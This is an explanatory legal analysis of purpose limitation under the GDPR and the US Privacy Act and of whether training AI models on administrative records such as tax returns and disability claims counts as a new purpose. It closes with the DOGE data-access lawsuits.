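# Purpose limitation law and the training of general-purpose AI on data collected for other ends

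## Purpose limitation and how a model is trained

Purpose limitation is the legal rule that whoever collects personal data for a stated purpose may not use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Most of the world's data protection laws include some version of it. The rule matters for AI because developers train models on very large amounts of text and other data. Governments hold a great deal of such data, much of it from people who had no choice but to supply it.

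Administrative data are records about people that a public body keeps because it runs a tax, benefits or health system. A tax return, for example, lists a person's income, employer and dependants. The person files it because the law compels them to, and the tax office uses it to work out what they owe. In a disability benefit claim, the claimant describes, often in their own words, what they can no longer do, and attaches medical evidence so that an official can decide whether to pay. A family doctor's record builds up over decades and may include things the patient has told nobody else. It is administrative data when a public body holds it, as is often the case in countries with a public health service. In the United States, a private practice usually holds the record, though parts of it reach the federal government with the bills for programmes such as Medicare, the public health insurance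 for older people.

### From a 1973 committee to the GDPR

Purpose limitation dates from the early years of government computing. In 1972 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) began to study how computers would affect record-keeping about people. Most of its members were not alarmed at first, but they grew more worried as they heard from more than 100 witnesses. Their findings were published in 1973 as HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles, including purpose limitation in close to its modern form. Under that principle, a person must have a way to prevent information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The committee also proposed that an organisation should not use identifiable data outside the stated purposes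 of its system "as reasonably understood by the individual", unless that individual had explicitly agreed. An agency would therefore gain little by describing its purposes vaguely, because the individual's reasonable understanding sets the limit.

Congress passed the Privacy Act within a year and a half. In *The Privacy Act of 1974*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, Stuessy (2023) attributes the Act to scandals such as Watergate and to alarm at federal data banks, which by then held more than 1.25 billion records on American residents. But Congress adopted a narrower version of the principle than the committee had wanted. Under the Act as now codified, an agency needs a person's written consent to disclose their record, unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. The agency's own staff can put the record to a new use in the course of their duties without that consent.

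Germany's 1983 Census Act required residents to answer questions about their work, housing and source of income, and it let municipalities use the answers to correct their population registers. Citizens challenged the Act in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the questions, provided that safeguards were improved, but struck down the comparison of answers with the registers and two other provisions on passing the data to other authorities. The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution, reasoning that people who cannot tell who knows what about them will avoid drawing attention to themselves, for instance by staying away from a public assembly.

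The German judges then considered data that the state compels people to provide, for example for taxes and social benefits. They held that the legislature must specify precisely what such data will be used for, and that keeping identifiable data for "undefined or yet to be defined purposes" is unconstitutional. They relaxed this for statistics, whose uses nobody can list in advance, but required strict confidentiality and early anonymisation. Nobody can list in advance the uses of a general-purpose AI model, which is trained to do many tasks, either. Opponents of training such a model on tax returns can therefore cite the ban on undefined purposes, while supporters can cite the looser rule for statistics.

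The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), written by what was then the joint forum of the EU's data protection authorities, traces the principle through a series of international texts. A 1974 Council of Europe resolution on public-sector data banks already let governments change the purpose if a law explicitly permitted it. Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty opened for signature in 1981, barred uses "incompatible" with the specified purposes. The EU adopted that word in a 1995 directive and kept it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) and has applied since May 2018. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars further processing incompatible with those purposes,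 with a special rule for research and statistics.

### Stating a purpose and keeping to it

Article 5(1)(b) contains two duties, and an organisation can break one while honouring the other.

The first duty is to state a purpose. According to the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, a purpose is specified if it is defined precisely enough to set the limits of the processing, and explicit if it is stated clearly and openly. To be legitimate, it must also comply with other law, such as the law against discrimination. Several other duties depend on this one, because nobody can judge how much data is necessary, or how long to keep it, without knowing what it is for. A tax office that said on its form only that it would use returns "to improve public services" would probably fail this duty, regardless of how it then used them.

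The second duty is to keep later uses compatible with the stated purpose. A new purpose can be lawful, but the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, must weigh factors such as the link between the old and new purposes and the consequences for the people concerned. Most taxpayers would expect the tax office to check their returns against their employers' wage reports, but not to sell their addresses to retailers. Training an AI model falls somewhere between these cases, and much of the legal argument is about which one it more closely resembles.

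American law has both duties but puts them in different provisions. Under the U.S. Code, a federal agency that asks someone for information must tell them, on the form or on a separate sheet they can keep, the principal purpose for which it intends to use the answers. It must also publish a system of records notice (SORN), which describes what each set of records holds and to whom the agency may disclose it. The duty to state a purpose is therefore quite demanding, while compatibility comes up mainly in the definition of a "routine use", a disclosure that the agency has announced in a SORN and that must be compatible with the purpose of collection.

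### Disclosure in one system, processing in the other

That difference goes back to a choice in the 1970s. As Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, the United States developed the fair information practices but applied them seriously only to government and credit reporting. European countries deepened the practices and applied them to all information processing, by companies as well as the state.

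Sources disagree somewhat about how far the Privacy Act is a law about disclosure. The overview in *Privacy Act*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies administrative procedure, cites a 1980 appeals court ruling that the Act's main purpose is to forbid disclosure. *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), presents it as a law about the whole life of a record, from collection to disposal. The statute supports this wider view, because an agency may maintain only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order, and the Act defines "maintain" to include "use". Still, the compatibility test applies when a record leaves the agency. Within the agency, the main control is the need-to-know exception, which lets employees see the records they need for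 their duties. An agency can also be very large. APDU points out that the "agency" is the whole Department of Homeland Security, not one of its parts, such as Customs and Border Protection.

The GDPR covers internal use of personal data as well as disclosure to outsiders. It applies to "processing", which means any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, alteration, retrieval, use, combination, dissemination and erasure. A tax official who opens an old return for a new reason has processed personal data, even if nobody else sees the file.

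The Privacy Act binds federal executive agencies, and only citizens and permanent residents have rights under it. It does not generally apply to state governments, private companies or a family doctor in private practice. The GDPR covers both public and private bodies, and its protections do not depend on citizenship.

### One disability claim on its way through training

Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on its past disability claims, including one from a former warehouse worker in a small town who has a rare spinal condition.

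An engineer first copies the claim from the agency's case database into separate storage, where the training will run. European law treats this as retrieval and storage, so a new processing operation begins before any AI is involved. Under American law, the copying counts as an internal use if the engineer works for the agency and needs the claim to do the job. If the storage belongs to another agency or an independent developer, the copying is a disclosure.

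Next, cleaning software turns scanned pages into text, removes duplicates and illegible pages, and often strips names and identity numbers. The GDPR's term for this is "adaptation or alteration". Cleaning could take the claim outside the Privacy Act while leaving it under the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the claim remains personal data as long as someone could identify the worker even indirectly, and the spinal condition, the town and the former employer might be enough. A "record" under the Privacy Act must contain a name, a number or some other identifying particular. APDU gives the example of a file with age, ZIP code and medical history, in which each entry carries a random number that no longer leads back to a person. Such a file contains no Privacy Act records.

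The engineers may then join the claim with other data in two ways. They might link it to the same worker's tax return and medical record to give the model a fuller picture. That is "combination" under the GDPR, and in the United States it can trigger separate rules on computer matching if the comparison serves certain purposes, such as checking eligibility for benefits. Or they might mix the claim into a large collection of web pages and books without linking it to other records about the worker. Linking is riskier. The Federal Constitutional Court warned in 1983 that seemingly insignificant data can gain new relevance when someone connects it with other data. Stuessy describes a similar American concern, the "mosaic effect", in which someone recreates sensitive information about a person by combining de-identified data with other available information.

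To train a language model, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose the claim reads "I can no longer lift boxes", and after "lift" the model gives "boxes" a probability of 2 per cent. Engineers measure the error as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so 2 per cent gives an error of about 3.9, while 50 per cent would give about 0.7. The software calculates how the error would change with each of the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. It then shifts every weight very slightly in the direction that makes "boxes" more likely, and moves on to the next piece of text.

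Developers usually train a model in at least two rounds. Pre-training is the first and broadest, often on trillions of tokens, so one disability claim is a tiny fraction of the data. Fine-tuning is later training of the same model on a smaller dataset, which might consist entirely of the agency's claims. A single claim tends to leave more of a trace in fine-tuning, especially if the software processes it several times. Under European law, both rounds are a "use". In the United States, if the agency's own staff run them on its own machines, both are internal uses and no disclosure has taken place.

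At the end of training, the agency has a file of weights. The file has no row for the warehouse worker, and nobody can look the worker up in it by name. This matters in the United States because most of the Privacy Act applies only to a system of records, which is a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name or another personal identifier. ACUS reports that courts look at whether the agency retrieves information this way in practice. In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the weights contain personal data. If the weights do, keeping the file is another processing operation under the GDPR. Otherwise, the GDPR does not apply to the file, although it did apply to every step that produced it.

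Finally, the agency may release the model by publishing the weights for download or by letting outsiders question it. If the model can reproduce a passage about the worker's spine, a European lawyer would call the release dissemination, and an American lawyer could argue that it is a disclosure, since the ban covers disclosure "by any means of communication". Both arguments are much weaker if the model cannot reproduce any such passage. Published weights are also hard to withdraw, because anyone may have kept a copy.

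An American agency could therefore complete nearly the whole sequence without disclosing anything, whereas a European agency would have to account for its purpose as soon as it copied the data.

### Models with one job and models with many

Purpose limitation concerns what a model is for, although the training steps are broadly similar for any purpose. A task-specific model has one defined job. For example, a tax office might train one to flag doubtful returns, using past returns and their audit results. The model produces a score, and the office can describe the model's purpose in a single line. That purpose is close to the reason the office collected the returns.

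The developer of a general-purpose model cannot say in advance everything its training data will be used for. The developer trains the model to predict text, and people later use it to draft letters, write software or ask about a rash. When a document such as a tax return is added to the training data, nobody has yet thought of most of those uses. The developer could give the purpose as "to train a general-purpose model", but whether that is specific enough is one of the main points in dispute.

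Many projects combine a general-purpose model with a narrow purpose. An agency can, for example, fine-tune a general-purpose model on disability claims so that it summarises files for caseworkers. The agency's purpose is narrow, but the model can still do everything it could do before. Only the agency's controls on access and use keep the purpose narrow, so those controls matter more to the legal case than they would for a model that can only produce a score.

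### Who trains, on which records, for what model, under which law

These four variables determine whether purpose limitation prevents a given project, and it helps to change them one at a time. In the first example, the US Social Security Administration's own staff train a model to sort disability claims by urgency. The claims stay inside the agency, the staff can plausibly say they need them for their duties, and the new purpose is close to the old one.

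If an outside developer does the training instead, for its own ends, the agency has to disclose the claims, which requires each claimant's consent or a statutory exception. If the agency's staff keep the work but add tax returns, they also have to satisfy section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, a confidentiality law specific to tax. If they use only the claims but train a general-purpose model, the need-to-know exception becomes harder to rely on, because it is unclear whose duties a model with no fixed job would serve. If a French benefits agency took on the original sorting project, it would have to show, before copying any claims, that sorting by urgency is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, or rely on the claimants' consent or a law that permits the new use.

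## Whether training is a new purpose

European law allows a new purpose that passes its five-factor compatibility test, so training is not forbidden merely because it is a new purpose. A tax or benefits office must justify training against the original purpose only if the training counts as new; otherwise, it may treat the training as part of the job it already does.

In American law the same disagreement comes up under the need-to-know exception and in the definition of a routine use.

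### What makes a purpose new

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applies the British version of the GDPR that the country kept after leaving the EU. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* describes reuse as using information for a purpose other than the one for which the organisation collected it. The ICO updated this guidance in March 2026, after Parliament amended the British rules, according to *Purpose limitation reimagined*, a commentary by the law firm Freeths.

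Courts have applied the idea to technology much older than AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR* describes an Irish case in which security camera footage was used in disciplinary proceedings. The court held that using the same footage for discipline was a different purpose from security, then examined whether the two purposes were incompatible.

Writing about the sales sector in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) argue that a purpose is different unless it is fully identical to the original one. A shop that takes an address to deliver a parcel and later uses it to train a recommender system has changed its purpose. Under this strict test, almost all training on existing records has a new purpose.

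Whether a use counts as a new purpose still depends on how one describes the original purpose. Using one person's tax return to check a neighbour's falls outside "to work out what this person owes" but inside "to administer income tax". Since the tax office writes the description, it has an incentive to choose the wider one. In 1973 the HEW committee went by what the individual would reasonably have understood. That still seems the best guide, though people could disagree about how it applies to a taxpayer who never thought about the matter.

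### The case that training is new

People who regard training as a new purpose usually argue that the tax office collected returns to run the tax system, while training has a different end, which is to produce a model. They add that the model remains after the office has settled the returns, that nobody can list all its uses in advance, and that the taxpayers did not expect it. Opponents have an answer to each of these premises, some of which support the conclusion much better than others.

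The ICO has given the fullest defence of the claim that training is a separate purpose. In its *Generative AI second call for evidence* (February 2024), it took the view that gathering a store of web-scraped data, developing a generative model and developing an application based on that model are different purposes, even if one organisation does all three. It reasoned that a developer that treats these stages as one purpose cannot check whether each kind of data is necessary, or whether it has told people what it is doing. A developer that reuses an old dataset to train a second model must also consider whether the new training is compatible with the original reason for collecting the data.

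One objection to treating training as a separate purpose is that a tax office trains a fraud model to catch false returns, so "producing a model" is an incomplete description of what it is doing. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, comes close to this view for systems with a single operational use. It considers the purpose of developing such a system to be directly related to the purpose of deploying it, so if the deployment purpose is specific and legitimate, the development purpose is too. Its example is a set of photographs of trains, with passengers on board, for training an algorithm that measures crowding at stations.

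But the CNIL still treats development and deployment as separate operations, each with its own legal basis and retention period. It is also addressing whether the purpose is clear, not whether it matches the purpose for which the data were collected. An organisation that takes photographs to build a dataset has no earlier purpose to depart from, whereas a tax office with thirty years of returns does. For a task-specific model, then, whether training is a new purpose depends on how close the task is to the reason for collection. A general-purpose model has no single task that could supply its purpose, so the premise that training is a new purpose holds.

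A model's permanence is weak evidence that training it was a new purpose. A tax return has served its purpose once the office has settled the tax and the time for appeals has passed, while a model trained on it may stay in use for years. A training manual that an inspector writes after reading a thousand returns may also stay in use for years, yet few people would say that the inspector had used the returns for a new purpose. The manual does not contain the returns, whereas a generative model may hold some of its training data in a form that someone can retrieve, as the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) points out. A model is also easy to copy and apply to millions of people. These are good reasons to worry about what happens to the model later, but they do not show that the office had a new purpose when it trained the model. For example, a fraud classifier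 that does the same job for ten years outlasts the returns without changing their use.

Expectation is the premise with the most support in regulators' guidance. For the ICO, a key factor in reusing data for training is what the person could reasonably expect when the processing of their data began. Someone who claimed a disability benefit in 2009 could not have expected their data to train a language model. Industry's response is that expectations evolve as people come to understand and accept a technology. *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025) makes this argument, and was published by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a policy group that drew on discussions among data protection officers from leading companies. For older data, the paper suggests stronger measures, such as fuller notices and opt-outs.

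The ICO had already rejected part of this argument in December 2024. It warned that the fact that a practice is common does not mean people reasonably expect it, particularly where an organisation trains generative AI on data they provided years earlier for another purpose. The warning applies with more force to administrative data, because taxpayers who object to the tax office training models must still file a return, while customers who dislike a shop's new notice can leave.

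Surprise alone is a poor test of whether a purpose is new. Many taxpayers would be surprised by how thoroughly the tax office compares their returns with employers' reports, but that comparison is part of collecting tax. Surprise matters more at the next step, when the controller has to show that a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

### Naming the uses of a general-purpose model

The remaining premise, that nobody can name the uses in advance, is the most specific to general-purpose models and supports the conclusion most directly. The tax office named its purpose when it collected the returns. If a model's uses include some that nobody has yet thought of, they cannot all fall within that purpose.

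Developers who answered the ICO's consultation said that open-ended uses made it hard to be explicit about a purpose at the development stage, and they wanted the rule read broadly for the sake of innovation. Some civil society groups, by contrast, said that a developer could not define a specific purpose at that stage at all. The law firm Cripps told the regulator that the "old (twentieth century) way" of applying purpose limitation cannot work for generative AI, because such a model responds to unpredictable inputs.

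Regulators have sought a middle position. The ICO considers "processing data for the purpose of developing a generative AI model" too broad a purpose, because a developer who states only that will struggle to show why it needs particular kinds of personal data. The ICO accepts that purposes are harder to define early in a model's life than close to deployment, but still expects developers to consider the types of deployment that could result and what the model will be able to do.

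The CNIL applies a similar idea by requiring the developer of a general-purpose system to state both the type of system and the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. One acceptable wording is the development of a large language model able to answer questions, write emails, reports and computer code, and translate, summarise, correct and classify text. "Development of a generative AI model" is insufficient because it lists no capabilities, and "development and improvement of an AI system" is insufficient because it includes neither the type nor the capabilities. The CNIL also recommends, as good practice, that developers name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions they have excluded by design and the intended conditions of use.

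The French test is easier to apply, but it is also too easy to meet, since the wording it accepts would fit most large language models on the market. A taxpayer who read that wording would learn what the software can do, but not who will use it or on whom. The test also covers only the duty to state a purpose, so a tax office could describe a language model exactly as the CNIL asks and still use tax returns for a purpose incompatible with collecting tax.

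The ICO has not published its own model wording for a sufficiently specific purpose. Respondents of every kind asked for examples, and it kept its position but said it would consider the request for its next guidance. Twelve of the sixteen respondents who used its survey form agreed with its analysis. This is weak evidence of wider opinion, because the largest group was the creative industries, many of which object to training on their work, and only one respondent identified as a member of the public. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO was still preparing a formal code on AI as of August 2026.

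### The case that training belongs to the old purpose

Those who deny that training is a new purpose distinguish ends from means. When a tax office replaces its calculation software, engineers may run last year's returns through the new version to check its answers. Most people would say the engineers are still administering tax. On this view, training is another such technical step. Funta and Kohlenz accept that the GDPR does not forbid processing for the same purpose merely because the technology has changed. But they deny that this principle covers machine learning, which they think often transforms the processing, and they warn against passing off extensive training as a technical variation.

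Training a model on old tax returns is comparable to testing tax software on them only if the model is confined to the original job of calculating tax. Test data normally leave no trace in the finished software, while training data determine what a model does. Engineers do change software in response to the errors they find, so old returns shape it as well, but the corrected software still only calculates tax. If a model can also write a marketing plan, nobody can call its training a means of collecting tax, because most of what the training makes possible has nothing to do with tax.

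A second defence is that training involves no decision about anyone. The software adjusts its weights to fit patterns across millions of tax returns, and no official learns anything about a particular taxpayer or treats them differently. In the consultation, many developers went further and said that their processing of personal data was purely incidental. The ICO answered that incidental processing is still processing. The absence of a decision also does not show that the purpose is unchanged. A researcher who interviews patients for a book makes no decision about them, but writing a book is plainly a different purpose from treating them. The absence of a decision is relevant to the consequences for the people concerned, which are a factor in the compatibility test. It can help a controller a good deal there, provided that the model does not reproduce its training data.

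The most persuasive argument is that improving a service is part of providing it. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership gives the example of a home security company whose cameras alert customers to unusual activity. The company has to retrain its model on customers' footage to reduce false alarms and recognise new threats, so the training may be necessary for the service they bought. Technology trade bodies told the ICO that development and deployment are cyclical in practice and that a rigid distinction between them could stifle innovation, but the ICO kept the distinction.

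"Improvement" has no natural limit, because almost any model would improve something. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership itself acknowledges that the EU's highest court reads contractual necessity strictly, as covering only what is objectively indispensable. The Centre's other example, a bank that trains a model to detect money laundering, is stronger because the law requires the bank to monitor transactions. The paper contrasts this duty with "optional product improvement". A tax office that trains a model to check returns is in a similar position, since checking them is its legal task. That argument would be much harder to make for a model that drafts press releases.

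The same paper also refers to "a new purpose of AI training" when discussing companies' own customer data. Its main argument is that reuse for this purpose can be compatible with the original one and rest on legitimate interests, a legal basis that public authorities cannot use under the GDPR when carrying out their tasks. So even an industry-backed defence of training does not depend on denying that the purpose is new.

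### Limits on the model instead of the data

All these arguments concern the moment of training. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier, argues that the analysis should extend to what happens once the model exists.

They imagine a research group at a public university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric disorders from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteer, the researchers anonymise the data, and the finished weights contain no personal data. The group then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on people who call its hotline. Because the model is anonymous, data protection law does not prevent the sale. The GDPR does apply when the insurer analyses a particular caller's voice, but the caller may have to consent to get a policy. The patients gave their recordings to improve treatment,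 but the resulting model leads to higher premiums for other people.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose closing this gap with two rules. Developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains on a dataset, even an anonymised one, would have to prove its original purpose and keep to it. Before training, a developer would also assess possible later uses, including unintended ones. If any were high-risk, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register, and an authority would decide whether the developer could publish the weights. The authority could instead require "hosted access", which lets outsiders send questions to the model without receiving a copy.

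Part of their justification is the need for trust, especially in public institutions, because people who fear misuse may stop volunteering data for research. They also argue that whoever holds the voice model has the power to estimate the mental health of almost anyone whose voice they can record, and that the law should control this power before someone uses it. Ordinary purpose limitation cannot do this because it protects the people in the training data, and the caller was never one of them.

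The proposal would severely restrict general-purpose models. Suppose a government trains one model on tax returns, disability claims and hospital records. If each dataset limits the model to the purpose for which that data was collected, the model can be used only for purposes that all three share, and there may be none. *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024), a German version of the argument, requires the model's purposes to be compatible with those of the data, which leaves somewhat more room. Even so, the rule would probably keep most administrative data out of general-purpose training, which its supporters might welcome. Financial firms that use generative AI, by contrast, told the ICO that fixing purposes at the development stage could prevent beneficial uses later.

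The scheme would also be hard to enforce, because an authority can inspect a register but cannot see what a company does with weights it has already downloaded. This is presumably why the scheme includes hosted access. The scheme is still a proposal, and the GDPR does not currently require a tax office that produces a truly anonymous model to restrict it to tax work.

### Four models trained on the same tax returns

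The arguments are easier to judge when the records stay the same and the model changes. Suppose a European tax office holds ten years of returns, along with letters from taxpayers and the results of its audits.

The case for finding a new purpose is weakest when a tax office trains a fraud classifier for its own use, on past returns and audit results, to pick out new returns that deserve a closer look. Checking returns was always part of administering the tax, and few taxpayers would be very surprised that a model now helps. Under the CNIL's approach to single-use systems, the purpose of the training follows from the purpose of the checks. Under Funta and Kohlenz's identity test, the training might still count as a new purpose, because working out one person's tax is not identical to learning how to spot another person's fraud. The office would then have to assess compatibility, and the close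 link between the purposes would give it a strong case. Either way, it has to justify how much data it uses, since most of the returns come from people who did nothing wrong. The argument that the purpose is unchanged would fail if the office passed the classifier to a credit agency, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

The tax office now fine-tunes a general-purpose model as a chatbot to answer taxpayers' questions about allowances and deadlines. Respondents to the ICO's consultation mostly agreed that fine-tuning is more likely to satisfy purpose limitation than initial training, because its purpose is more specific. Helping people file correctly is also close to the reason the office holds their letters, so the argument that training improves a service has some force.

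The argument is much weaker for the returns themselves. A chatbot can learn the rules on allowances from published guidance, and it is hard to see why it would need to know what a particular dentist earned in 2021. The claim that training only extracts patterns is also unreliable here, because a classifier produces a score, but a chatbot produces text and might repeat one taxpayer's details to another. The office could reasonably defend training on letters with identifying details removed, but it would need a reason beyond "better service" to add the returns.

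Suppose next that the office contributes its returns to a general-purpose model that officials in every ministry will use to draft letters, summarise files and answer questions. The comparison with software testing no longer works, because the training does not serve one particular job. The office also cannot say that it is improving its own service, since most of the services belong to other bodies. Its best remaining argument is that the state is a single organisation serving the public, but the Federal Constitutional Court's 1983 ruling against passing census answers to other authorities gives that argument little support.

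The office also cannot justify a government-wide model as a small step from earlier uses of the returns, such as training a classifier that then led to a chatbot. Funta and Kohlenz reject this kind of reasoning because the GDPR requires each later purpose to be compared with the purpose of collection, however many steps lie in between. The office could argue more modestly that the returns only teach the model how official documents are worded, but it would then have to explain why blank forms, guidance notes and invented examples would not work just as well.

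**The same model sold to the public.** Finally, the government sells access to the model to customers including lenders, employers and people who want help writing a speech. The government could still describe its purpose precisely enough for the CNIL by listing the type of model and its foreseeable capabilities. But selling a product is very different from collecting tax, and taxpayers would not expect it. The ICO treats both as signs of incompatibility and says an organisation in this position is likely to need people's consent. Consent would be a poor solution for a tax office, because it would have to ask millions of people who depend on its decisions. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership itself warns that such an imbalance of power may make consent invalid in public services.

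The innovation and revenue that supporters of the sale would probably cite may be real benefits, but neither links the model to the reason people filed their returns. The strongest argument for the sale is that the model contains only patterns. If that is correct, and the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict the sale of the finished model. The office would still have needed to justify copying the returns and training on them, when every return was personal data and it already planned the sale.

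## Training inside a US agency under the Privacy Act

Under the Privacy Act, a US agency that uses its own staff to train a model on its own records does not have to show that training is compatible with the reason it collected the records. Whether the project is lawful depends mostly on whether the training data are protected records, whether the agency has disclosed them to anyone, and whether the recipients needed them for their work.

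### Records, training files and weights

The Act's ban on disclosure covers any record "contained in a system of records". A record must include a name or other identifier, such as a fingerprint, voice print or photograph. A system counts as a system of records only if the agency uses such identifiers to retrieve information from it.

Suppose the Social Security Administration (SSA) copies two million disability claims from its case database into a training file. If the claims still include names or Social Security numbers, they are records. The file is probably not a system of records, because the engineers process it in bulk and never look anyone up in it. The SSA might therefore argue that the ban does not cover the file.

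That argument is weak, because the claims came from a database that is a system of records. *Using AI to Improve the Government* (Frazier, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, quotes a reading of the Act that forbids disclosing without consent any information "retrieved from a protected record". On that reading, the restriction applies however engineers store the copy. Storage does affect the duty to publish a notice, which applies only to systems of records, so the SSA could probably create the file without announcing it.

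The SSA could avoid the problem by removing the identifiers, but this is harder with free text than with a table. Deleting the name field doesn't remove the claimant's name from a letter they signed or from a doctor's report that mentions it.

The Privacy Act, which Congress wrote for databases, does not settle whether the weights of a finished model are a system of records. The weights are only numbers, so they fit the Act's definitions badly. But if a user types a claimant's name and the model supplies the right diagnosis, a lawyer could argue that the weights hold information about that person together with an identifier. To make the weights a system of records, the agency would also have to retrieve information from the model by name in practice. The same weights could therefore be a system of records in an office where caseworkers type in names to get claimants' histories, but not in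 one where they use the model to draft letters.

### Loading records into a model on agency computers

Frazier's February 2025 article was about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created by executive order on 20 January to modernise government technology. Its staff were reportedly feeding sensitive Department of Education data into an AI system to look for spending to cut. Frazier argued that this probably broke the Privacy Act. The data were records, and courts treat both transferring a record and granting access to it as disclosure, so feeding them into the AI system disclosed them to whichever company supplied it. In Frazier's view, the exception for routine uses did not apply, and neither did the need-to-know exception, because DOGE's staff were not employees of the department.

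Frazier conceded that disclosure would be "a closer question" if the model ran locally on federal computers, as it would at an agency that trains in-house. The article did not resolve that question. It argued instead that giving DOGE's staff access to the records was probably a disclosure in itself, whatever the staff did with the records afterwards.

The Act's wording favours the agency on the closer question of whether training discloses a record. The ban covers disclosure "to any person, or to another agency", and software on the agency's own server is neither. *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, collects several official definitions of disclosure. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, defines it as providing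 "personal review" of a record, or a copy, to someone other than the person it describes. The Social Security Administration (SSA) defines it as making a record available to "another party". These definitions all involve a recipient, and the only recipients in a training run are the people who can open the files.

Those people count even if they work for the agency. The same opinion held that OPM had disclosed records to DOGE's staff by giving them access, whether or not they logged in. If the SSA gives twelve engineers access to the training file, it has disclosed the claims to all twelve, even if they only monitor the error figures and never open a claim. Although the records stay inside the agency, the Act treats this access as disclosure and need to know as an exception to the ban on disclosure, so the agency must be able to rely on that exception for each engineer.

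Disclosure can happen again once the model is in use. If an internal chatbot repeats a claimant's diagnosis to someone in the building maintenance office, the agency has communicated information from a record to an employee who has no need for it.

### What counts as a need

The need-to-know exception covers only the agency's own employees, and having a badge and an email account does not always make someone an employee for this purpose. According to the New York opinion, the federal appeals court in Washington looks at what work people do, where they do it and who supervises them. Someone on loan to several agencies can be an employee of only one at a time. This could be a problem for AI projects that borrow engineers from a central team. An engineer who works at the SSA for two months but takes instructions from the White House may not be an SSA employee.

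The Act does not define "need". Courts consider whether officials examined the record in connection with their assigned duties and had to do so to perform them properly. In 1974 the Senate committee behind the Act expected employees to challenge a colleague who asked for a record without a clear need. It worried about requests with "personal, political or commercial motives unrelated to the agency's administrative mission".

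The weakness of this test is that the agency assigns the duties. If the head of the SSA tells a team to build a model from old claims, the team needs old claims to do its job. The test does not depend on why the claimant supplied the information.

The requirement that officials "had to" examine the record is more demanding. A team building a model to sort claims by urgency needs real claims, but probably not bank details. A team building a general-purpose model has a harder case to make. If the model is meant to write clear official English, it is difficult to explain why anyone had to see a claimant's psychiatric history. The more broadly an agency describes its model's uses, the harder it is to identify a duty that requires these particular records.

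### Relevance, and the statement on the form

Two other duties sound closer to purpose limitation. The first requires an agency to keep only information that is relevant and necessary to its functions.

This duty does little to limit training. The SSA already needs its claims to pay benefits, so they pass the test whether or not the agency builds a model. The test also depends on the agency's purposes in general, not on the purpose for which it collected a particular record, and an executive order can add to those purposes. If the President ordered the SSA to develop AI tools, the agency could argue that old claims were necessary for that too. The duty is a stronger limit on keeping files merely because they might help train a future model, when the agency would otherwise have destroyed them.

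The second duty, to state the principal purpose when asking for information, concerns only the agency's intention at the time. The SSA told people who claimed disability benefits in 2009 that it would use their answers to decide their claims. Training a model on those claims in 2026 does not make that statement false, and the duty does not require the agency to notify the claimants again. An agency that already plans to train on the answers should arguably say so on new forms, but it could object that training is only a secondary purpose.

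### The lawsuits over DOGE

The need-to-know exception is therefore the main limit on internal training, and the lawsuits over DOGE are its main recent test. The executive order that created DOGE required agencies to give it access to their data systems as far as the law allowed, and unions and other groups began to sue within weeks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) listed ten suits based mainly on the Privacy Act that were pending that September. All sought to block access to databases. None of the rulings described below decided a question about model training, but they matter here because engineers also need access to records to train a model on them.

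The plaintiffs generally argued that DOGE did not need so much data to make government more efficient, and in some cases that its staff did not really work for the agency. The agencies replied that they had formally hired these people, and that a broad mandate required broad access. Most of the early rulings were on preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders that a court grants only if the plaintiffs are likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm it could not later repair.

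### Social Security

The SSA holds bank details, tax information and medical histories, and pays benefits to nearly 72 million people. When DOGE asked for access to data that identified individuals, career officials resisted and some resigned. A new acting head then granted the request. Three organisations representing seven million people sued in Maryland, and in April 2025 the trial judge barred DOGE's team from accessing the identifiable data.

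The government asked the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and several neighbouring states, to suspend the order, but the court refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*, Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had more access than all but the SSA's most experienced and trusted staff, and that the record showed "no need for such access". In June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the order in a brief decision, without discussing need to know.

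On 10 April 2026, the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit cancelled the injunction by nine votes to six in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Three judges in the majority reasoned that damages, or a later order to destroy the data, might repair the harm. The other six considered themselves bound by the Supreme Court's decision. The lead opinion expressly left open whether the plaintiffs were likely to win, so the court did not decide whether DOGE's team had needed the data.

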